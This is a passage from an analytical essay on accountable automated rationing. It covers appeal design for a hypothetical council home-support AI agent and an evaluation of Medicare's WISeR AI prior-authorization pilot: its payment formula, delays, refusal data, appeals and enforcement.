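The home-support service could face a similar problem. Suppose it discovers that for six months the agent gave carers' health half the weight the panel had set. It reruns all 2,400 referrals and finds 60 people who should have had places. Taking support away from the 60 people who got those places would be cruel, because they relied on the service's decision. Reserving 60 of the next places for the people it wrongly refused would pass the loss on to new applicants. The council made the mistake, so it should pay for 60 extra places, which would cost £240,000. It would also owe an apology, and perhaps compensation, to anyone whose health had declined too far for a place to help.

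### Requirements for a workable appeal

Appeals need a time limit for the operator as well as the applicant, because a month of home support is of little use if it arrives three months late. The service could give people 20 working days to appeal and itself ten to answer, or three days in an emergency. People who can't write could get help by phone. Any support a person already receives should continue until the appeal ends. The Minnesota judge treated this as important, noting that the court had found no irreparable harm in an earlier case where benefits continued during the appeal.

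The reviewer has to be independent of the model. A person who sees a score of 61 before reading the letter may look for reasons to agree with it, so the reviewer should talk to the applicant and record a judgment before seeing the score. Running the case through the same model again, or through another model built on it, would mostly repeat the error. Since Marsh has already reviewed the man's refusal, a colleague should hear his appeal. The council can check whether reviewers are independent by occasionally giving them a test case with a score it knows to be wrong and counting how many notice.

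Reviewers also need the power to reverse the result, which they can use only if the service has a place to give. If all 100 places have gone, an applicant who wins an appeal gets only a letter of apology. The service could use one of the three places it holds back each month for exceptions, or guarantee the applicant the first place next month. If appeals regularly succeed after the places run out, the council should pay for more places. Managers must not count reversals against the reviewers who make them.

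Finally, reviewers' findings have to reach the panel that can change the rule. For each reversal, the reviewer would record whether the agent misread a fact, the letter left one out, or the rule gave a bad result on correct facts. If the agent makes the same kind of misreading several times, the service should correct the agent and search its past refusals for others. Cases where the rule gave a bad result should go to the panel, along with complaints like the man's about counting carers. The panel could consider such complaints together every three months and publish its answers. It should be more willing to reconsider than NICE's appeal panel. New evidence or an unforeseen effect on some group should be enough. If the panel still decided to count carers equally, the man would not get a place, but he would have an answer from the people who could have changed the rule.

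## Medicare's AI prior-authorization pilot judged against the four conditions

Traditional Medicare rarely requires prior authorization, meaning approval before a doctor treats a patient. In 2023, the requirement applied to less than 1% of its spending on doctors' services and outpatient care, according to Ohio State University's *New Medicare coverage model broadens prior authorization requirements*. On January 1, 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, began a six-year AI prior-authorization pilot in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* (2025) calls it one of the largest expansions of prior authorization in traditional Medicare's history.

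WISeR covers 13 services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, including steroid injections in the spine, implanted nerve stimulators and some knee surgery for arthritis. A private company reviews the requests in each state: Genzeon in New Jersey, Innovaccer in Ohio, Virtix Health in Washington, Zyter in Arizona, Cohere Health in Texas and Humata Health in Oklahoma.

Medicare has no fixed number of injections to share out, so these patients, unlike the home-support applicants, do not compete for places. Coverage rules set the limit by defining who needs each treatment.

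### A request from start to finish

*Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that Bill Curry, a 65-year-old Oklahoma rancher, had driven two and a half hours to Oklahoma City every quarter for a spinal injection. In February his clinic told him he now needed approval first, so he went home and came back about a month later. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2025, updated May 2026) sets out what should happen to a request like his.

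1. The doctor or clinic sends the request with medical records that show the patient meets the coverage rules. It can go to the contractor or to Medicare's regular claims processor, which forwards it.
2. The contractor checks that the request is complete and belongs in the pilot. Its software and clinicians then compare the records with the rules. CMS lets each contractor choose its own technology, and the software may approve a request without any human review.
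3. Before a refusal, a clinician with relevant expertise must review the case and confirm that it does not meet the rules. The contractor may also refuse a request because of technical errors.
4. The contractor should answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient. An approval lasts 120 days.
5. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as necessary and ask to speak to a specialist who works for the contractor. A decision should follow within 24 hours of that conversation.
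6. The doctor can also go ahead with the treatment and bill Medicare, which will deny the claim. Only then can the doctor or patient make a formal appeal.

Doctors may skip prior authorization. The contractor then reviews the claim after the treatment and before Medicare pays, so the doctor risks not being paid.

### The record so far

Most of what the public knows about the contractors' performance comes from a lawsuit. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, asked CMS for records in January 2026, sued in March, and released about 1,000 pages in September. Cohen's *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (2026) describes those pages. CMS's letters to four of the six contractors became public on October 27. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* reports what they contain.

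| Date of letter | Contractor | Problem that CMS raised | Contractor's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 6 | Genzeon | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and said it had fixed most of the causes |
| February 20 | Innovaccer | Online portal still not working after an extension to February 5 | None in the release |
| February 27 | Zyter | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients | Blamed technical problems and a late start; said clinical review was unaffected |
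| March 17 | Virtix | Blank or incomplete letters, and "denial patterns that raise questions" | None in the release |

The longest wait EFF reports from the records is 83 days, for a request that should have taken three. In an April survey by the Washington State Hospital Association, 16 hospitals said that procedures they used to complete in about two weeks now took four to eight weeks just to get approved. Hospitals dislike the extra paperwork, and a senator who opposes the pilot published the survey, but CMS also found delays. About six months after the launch, the agency ordered Virtix to file a corrective action plan, according to *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*. Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026) attributes the order to missed 72-hour deadlines.

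There is much less data on refusals. Two contractors refused more than 20,000 requests between them in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. EFF gives no rates for the other four, so nobody can use its account to rank the six. Virtix's high refusal rate may mean that it received many requests for unnecessary care or many with missing records, or that it applied the rules wrongly. CMS's letter shows that the agency suspected a problem with the decisions, but it doesn't establish that there was one.

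### CMS's defense

CMS argues that the pilot only enforces existing rules. Contractors must follow Medicare's national and local coverage rules, and CMS promises in its *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Provider Factsheet* that the pilot will adopt any changes to them. The agency also tried to choose services that could be delayed without danger. In its request for applications, CMS notes that unnecessary procedures, particularly surgical ones, can themselves injure patients.

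The agency points to three further safeguards. A clinician reviews every refusal, a contractor loses its payment for a case if the patient or doctor wins an appeal, and a contractor earns less if it performs poorly.

Requiring a clinician for refusals but not for approvals is a good design because it makes the more harmful mistake, wrongly refusing care, slower and more expensive to make. It protects patients only if the clinicians examine each case. CMS could show whether they do by publishing how often clinicians disagree with the software and how long they spend on each refusal.

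### How contractors earn money

Medicare's regular claims processors receive payment for what their reviews cost. WISeR contractors receive a share of the spending they avert. For each refusal that stands, the CMS formula comes to

payment = average cost of the service × (1 − past refusal rate) × 25% × quality multiplier

The average cost is what Medicare typically pays in that area for a claim that includes the service. The past refusal rate is the share of such claims that Medicare denied as medically unnecessary in 2025. The formula accounts for this rate because the contractor should not earn money for savings that Medicare was already making. The quality multiplier depends on a score for factors such as timeliness and accuracy.

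Suppose a service costs Medicare $1,000 and the past refusal rate was 3%.

| Decision | Quality score | Multiplier | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal that stands | 85% to 100% | 100% | $242.50 |
| Refusal that stands | 60% to 84% | 95% | $230.38 |
| Refusal that stands | Under 60% | 90% | $218.25 |
| Approval | Any | – | $0 |

The worst possible quality score costs a contractor only 10% of its payment. A contractor with 1,000 standing refusals and a top score would earn $242,500. If it refused carelessly and ended up with 1,150 standing refusals and a score in the lowest band, it would earn about $251,000. The penalty no longer deters careless refusals once they raise the number of standing refusals by more than about 11% (1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.11).

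Losing the payment after a successful appeal is also a weak deterrent, because the contractor only gives back what it should never have received. Suppose doctors and patients get 40% of wrongful refusals reversed. The contractor keeps $242.50 for each of the other 60%, so a wrongful refusal is worth an average of $145.50 before the cost of reviewing it. To bring that down to zero, CMS would have to charge a penalty for each reversal of

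penalty = payment × (1 − p) ÷ p

where p is the share reversed. In this example the penalty would be $242.50 × 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or about $364. It should apply only when the contractor already had the records that justified approval.

The formula counts a refusal that nobody reverses as a saving on unnecessary care. This proxy fails in the same way as using health costs to measure need. The contractor earns the same amount whether a doctor gives up on a request because the treatment was pointless or because the clinic has no staff to argue. The contractor can also earn that amount for a refusal over a technical error, if the request contained the basic billing details and the doctor never gets the refusal reversed.

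The exemption for reliable doctors creates a similar conflict. Doctors who make at least ten requests in an assessment period and have at least 90% of them approved can stop asking for permission, so two refusals out of ten would disqualify a doctor. A contractor's own decisions determine who qualifies, and it earns nothing from doctors who are exempt.

CMS has a reason for paying this way. A company whose costs are covered whatever it finds has little incentive to look for waste, and Medicare pays nothing under WISeR for reviews that avert no spending. The formula doesn't prove that any contractor has refused care for profit. Innovaccer told CMS before the launch that it would approve every request until its software was ready, which would have earned it nothing. But when a contractor's refusals look suspicious, as Virtix's did, patients can't tell whether it is applying the rules strictly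 or refusing care for profit.

### The written limit and the effective limit

The written limit in WISeR is the coverage rules, and the effective limit is the line between patients who get the treatment and those who don't. CMS can truthfully say that it has not changed the coverage rules, even though the pilot changes which patients get the treatment.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, relies on a similar distinction in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026). GAO had to decide whether CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress before it began. The health department argued that its announcement was only guidance. GAO disagreed, because a change in procedure can affect the outcome even if the criteria stay the same. Medicare's regular processors had checked only a small percentage of claims before paying them.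 Under WISeR, contractors check nearly every request for the selected services, except those from exempt doctors.

The pilot is meant to stop treatment that doesn't meet the coverage rules, and more checking should stop some of it, but delays and errors also stop treatment that meets the rules. Suppose 800 patients in one state meet the coverage rules for an injection.

| | Patients |
|---|---|
| Meet the written rules | 800 |
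| Give up while waiting for an answer (5%) | 40 |
| Receive a decision | 760 |
| Wrongly refused (10% of decisions) | 76 |
| Never get the refusal reversed (half) | 38 |
| Eligible but untreated | 78 |

Almost 10% of eligible patients go without care, even though the rules haven't changed. An audit of refusals would find the 38 who were refused but miss the 40 who went without care and were never refused. The contractor earns money from the 38 and nothing from the 40, so it has no direct financial reason to delay, though it also loses little by being slow.

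The effective limit may also have differed greatly between states. If Innovaccer did what it told CMS it would, Ohio had almost no limit on these services at first, while Virtix was refusing more than half of the requests it decided in Washington. Local coverage rules could hardly explain so wide a gap. Approval did not guarantee prompt treatment in Ohio. One provider there complained in March of waiting more than a month and a half for the tracking number that doctors need for billing, which Medicare's systems should produce in 24 to 36 hours.

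The best evidence that WISeR has changed who gets treated is a study by Neprash and Barnett, which JAMA published on October 26. The study used electronic health records to compare the pilot's first six months with what happened in other states. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarized it on November 11.

| Services | Change in pilot states | Change in other states |
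|---|---|---|
| Epidural steroid injections | −7% | +14% |
| Other services in the pilot | −22% | −4% |
| Services CMS planned to include but did not | −2% | +5% |

The last row makes the result more convincing. If doctors in the six states had been cutting back for some unrelated reason, the services that CMS left out at the last moment should also have fallen sharply, but the study found no significant change in them. The records include patients who are not in Medicare, so the effect on Medicare patients may be larger than these figures suggest.

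The initial drop in treatment shrank between the first quarter and the second. Doctors may have learned what the contractors wanted to see, or patients may have received postponed treatment later. Early backlogs could also have contributed, in which case the pilot's failures caused part of the initial drop. The effective limit did move, but the researchers could not tell whether the treatments that patients missed would have been wasteful.

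Estimates of the pilot's savings also need caution. Medicare introduced a flat price for skin substitutes, which cover chronic wounds, on the day WISeR began. Think Global Health's *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans* reports that this price cut should save nearly $20 billion a year by itself. Anyone who compares Medicare's spending on these services before and after January 2026 could credit the pilot with savings that came from the new price.

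### Relevance

The written rules do well on relevance. They rest on clinical evidence, and patients can reasonably accept that a public insurer should not pay for an operation that is unlikely to help them. CMS was also right to prefer services that already had coverage rules, because this meant contractors did not have to invent criteria.

CMS's belief that these patients could safely wait was less sound. The pilot covers a procedure for spinal fractures, and one Ohio provider described three patients crying at the bedside while they waited for approval. A treatment can be urgent to someone in severe pain even if nobody will die without it this week. People who fill in feedback forms are not a random sample, but a few such cases are enough to show that CMS should count delay as a harm when it chooses services.

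We don't know whether the contractors' real reasons match the written ones. EFF asked for any tests of the software's accuracy and bias, but its list of the records released so far mentions no such tests and no measurement of how refusals affect different groups, which Heinrichs would require. CMS is still producing documents, so tests like these may exist. Until someone publishes them, the pilot meets this condition only formally.

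### Publicity

CMS has published more about its limit than many operators do. The coverage rules and the payment formula are public, and CMS's *WISeR Provider and Supplier Operational Guide* (2025) lists the records a doctor must send for each service. Contractors must also post the clinical criteria on their websites and give a detailed explanation for each refusal.

In practice, some patients and doctors received no explanation, so a rule requiring reasons did not help them. Zyter had sent no decision letters by late February, and some of Virtix's letters were blank or incomplete.

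The pilot meets the publicity condition for its rules but not for its performance data, which has been the hardest information to get. *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026) reported that Democratic members of Congress were still asking CMS for more data in June. The public first saw the February and March letters in late October, and only because a private group had sued. By then doctors had spent most of the year deciding whether to keep offering these treatments without knowing whether their own delays were typical. CMS already collects the number of approvals and refusals, the time each decision takes and the results of resubmissions. It could publish these figures every month for each contractor without revealing any company's code.

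### Appeals

Allowing unlimited resubmissions is generous, and a conversation between two specialists can correct a misunderstanding faster than a formal hearing. This system is probably better than an appeal for a doctor who forgot to attach a scan.

It is much weaker when the contractor is wrong and will not reverse its decision. Resubmissions return to the company that made the first decision, and the specialist on the phone works for a company that earns money if the refusal stands. The patient can get an independent review only by first finding a doctor who will provide the treatment despite the refusal. That doctor must warn the patient in writing that Medicare is not expected to pay, so a patient who cannot risk the bill has no formal appeal. People in private Medicare Advantage plans can appeal a refusal before treatment, so the pilot gives patients in traditional Medicare less protection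 on this point.

The process also depends mainly on doctors. Patients receive a copy of the decision, but the doctor resubmits the request and asks for the conversation. A patient whose doctor is too busy to argue can do little. Neither route lets anyone challenge the software itself or a contractor's usual reading of a rule.

The contractors' reversal rates would show how well resubmission works, but they would not include mistaken refusals that no one challenged. On present evidence, WISeR's procedures are good for fixing paperwork but poor for resolving disagreements.

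### Enforcement

CMS has acted fairly quickly on some failures. It wrote to Genzeon five weeks after the launch, threatened to withhold Innovaccer's payments and later ordered Virtix to explain how it would meet its deadlines. CMS can also audit a company or end its participation, and it has commissioned an independent evaluation.

These actions mostly concerned things that are easy to count, such as late decisions, missing letters and a broken portal. Parker Poe notes that CMS's findings against Virtix concerned its operations, not the accuracy of its AI. In March the agency had also questioned the pattern of Virtix's refusals, which matters more to patients, but the public still doesn't know what it concluded. There is also no sign that CMS has reopened those refusals to see whether patients missed care they were entitled to.

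CMS also has a conflict of interest, because it designed the pilot, wants it to save money and judges whether it is working. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer warned that its software lacked features and had not been fully tested, but CMS kept to the start date. An outside body with the power to delay the launch might have done so.

Congress is the main outside check, and so far it has not stopped the pilot. In June a House committee approved a ban on funding the pilot, but the bill stalled. In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to overturn it. The pilot could still lose its funding, because the current stopgap spending law expires on December 11 and Democrats take control of both chambers in January. But although Congress can end a program, it would have difficulty noticing that a contractor was misreading a coverage rule.

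Enforcement will matter more if the pilot grows. According to EFF, a CMS planning document from June 2025 lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possible additions in future years. A delay of 83 days would be far more dangerous for patients who need these services, so before adding them, CMS should use audits to show that contractors meet their deadlines and refuse the right requests.

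### A checklist for enforcement

Anyone who buys or regulates a system that refuses people should be able to answer four questions before it starts.

| Question | WISeR's answer | A stronger answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who audits it? | CMS, which also designed and runs the pilot | A body that does not benefit from the savings and publishes its findings |
| What data do auditors see? | Decisions, waiting times, resubmissions and appeal results | These, plus the software's recommendation, the clinician's decision, the time spent on it and the software version |
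| Who is paid for what? | Contractors, for refusals that stand | Contractors, for correct and timely decisions of either kind, with a penalty for avoidable wrongful refusals |
| What stops the system? | CMS chooses a remedy case by case | Published triggers that take effect without a new decision |

Auditors should review a random sample of approvals as well as refusals. If they checked only refusals, a contractor could satisfy them by approving every request without reviewing it. Under a fixed fee, this would be the contractor's easiest way to make money, and Medicare would be paying for reviews that weren't done.

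Under a simple trigger, a request would count as approved if the contractor had not answered within three days, and the contractor would receive no fee. If more than 5% of its decisions in a month were late, or if auditors found that more than 5% of its refusals were wrong, the contractor would lose the power to refuse requests until it had fixed the problem. Some doctors would get wasteful treatments approved in the meantime. But Medicare paid for most of the treatments in the pilot without prior authorization until December 2025, so doing so again for a few weeks would cost money without creating a new danger. Innovaccer had a similar plan to approve every request until its software worked.

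The home-support service cannot fall back on approving everyone, because it has only 100 places for 400 applicants. Its council would need a substitute ready before the agent failed, such as having caseworkers rank applicants with the published formula, and staff would have to practice using it. The council should also pay the agent's supplier the same amount whether or not the places are filled. If the supplier earned a share of any unspent money, it would have the same reason as a WISeR contractor to turn people away.
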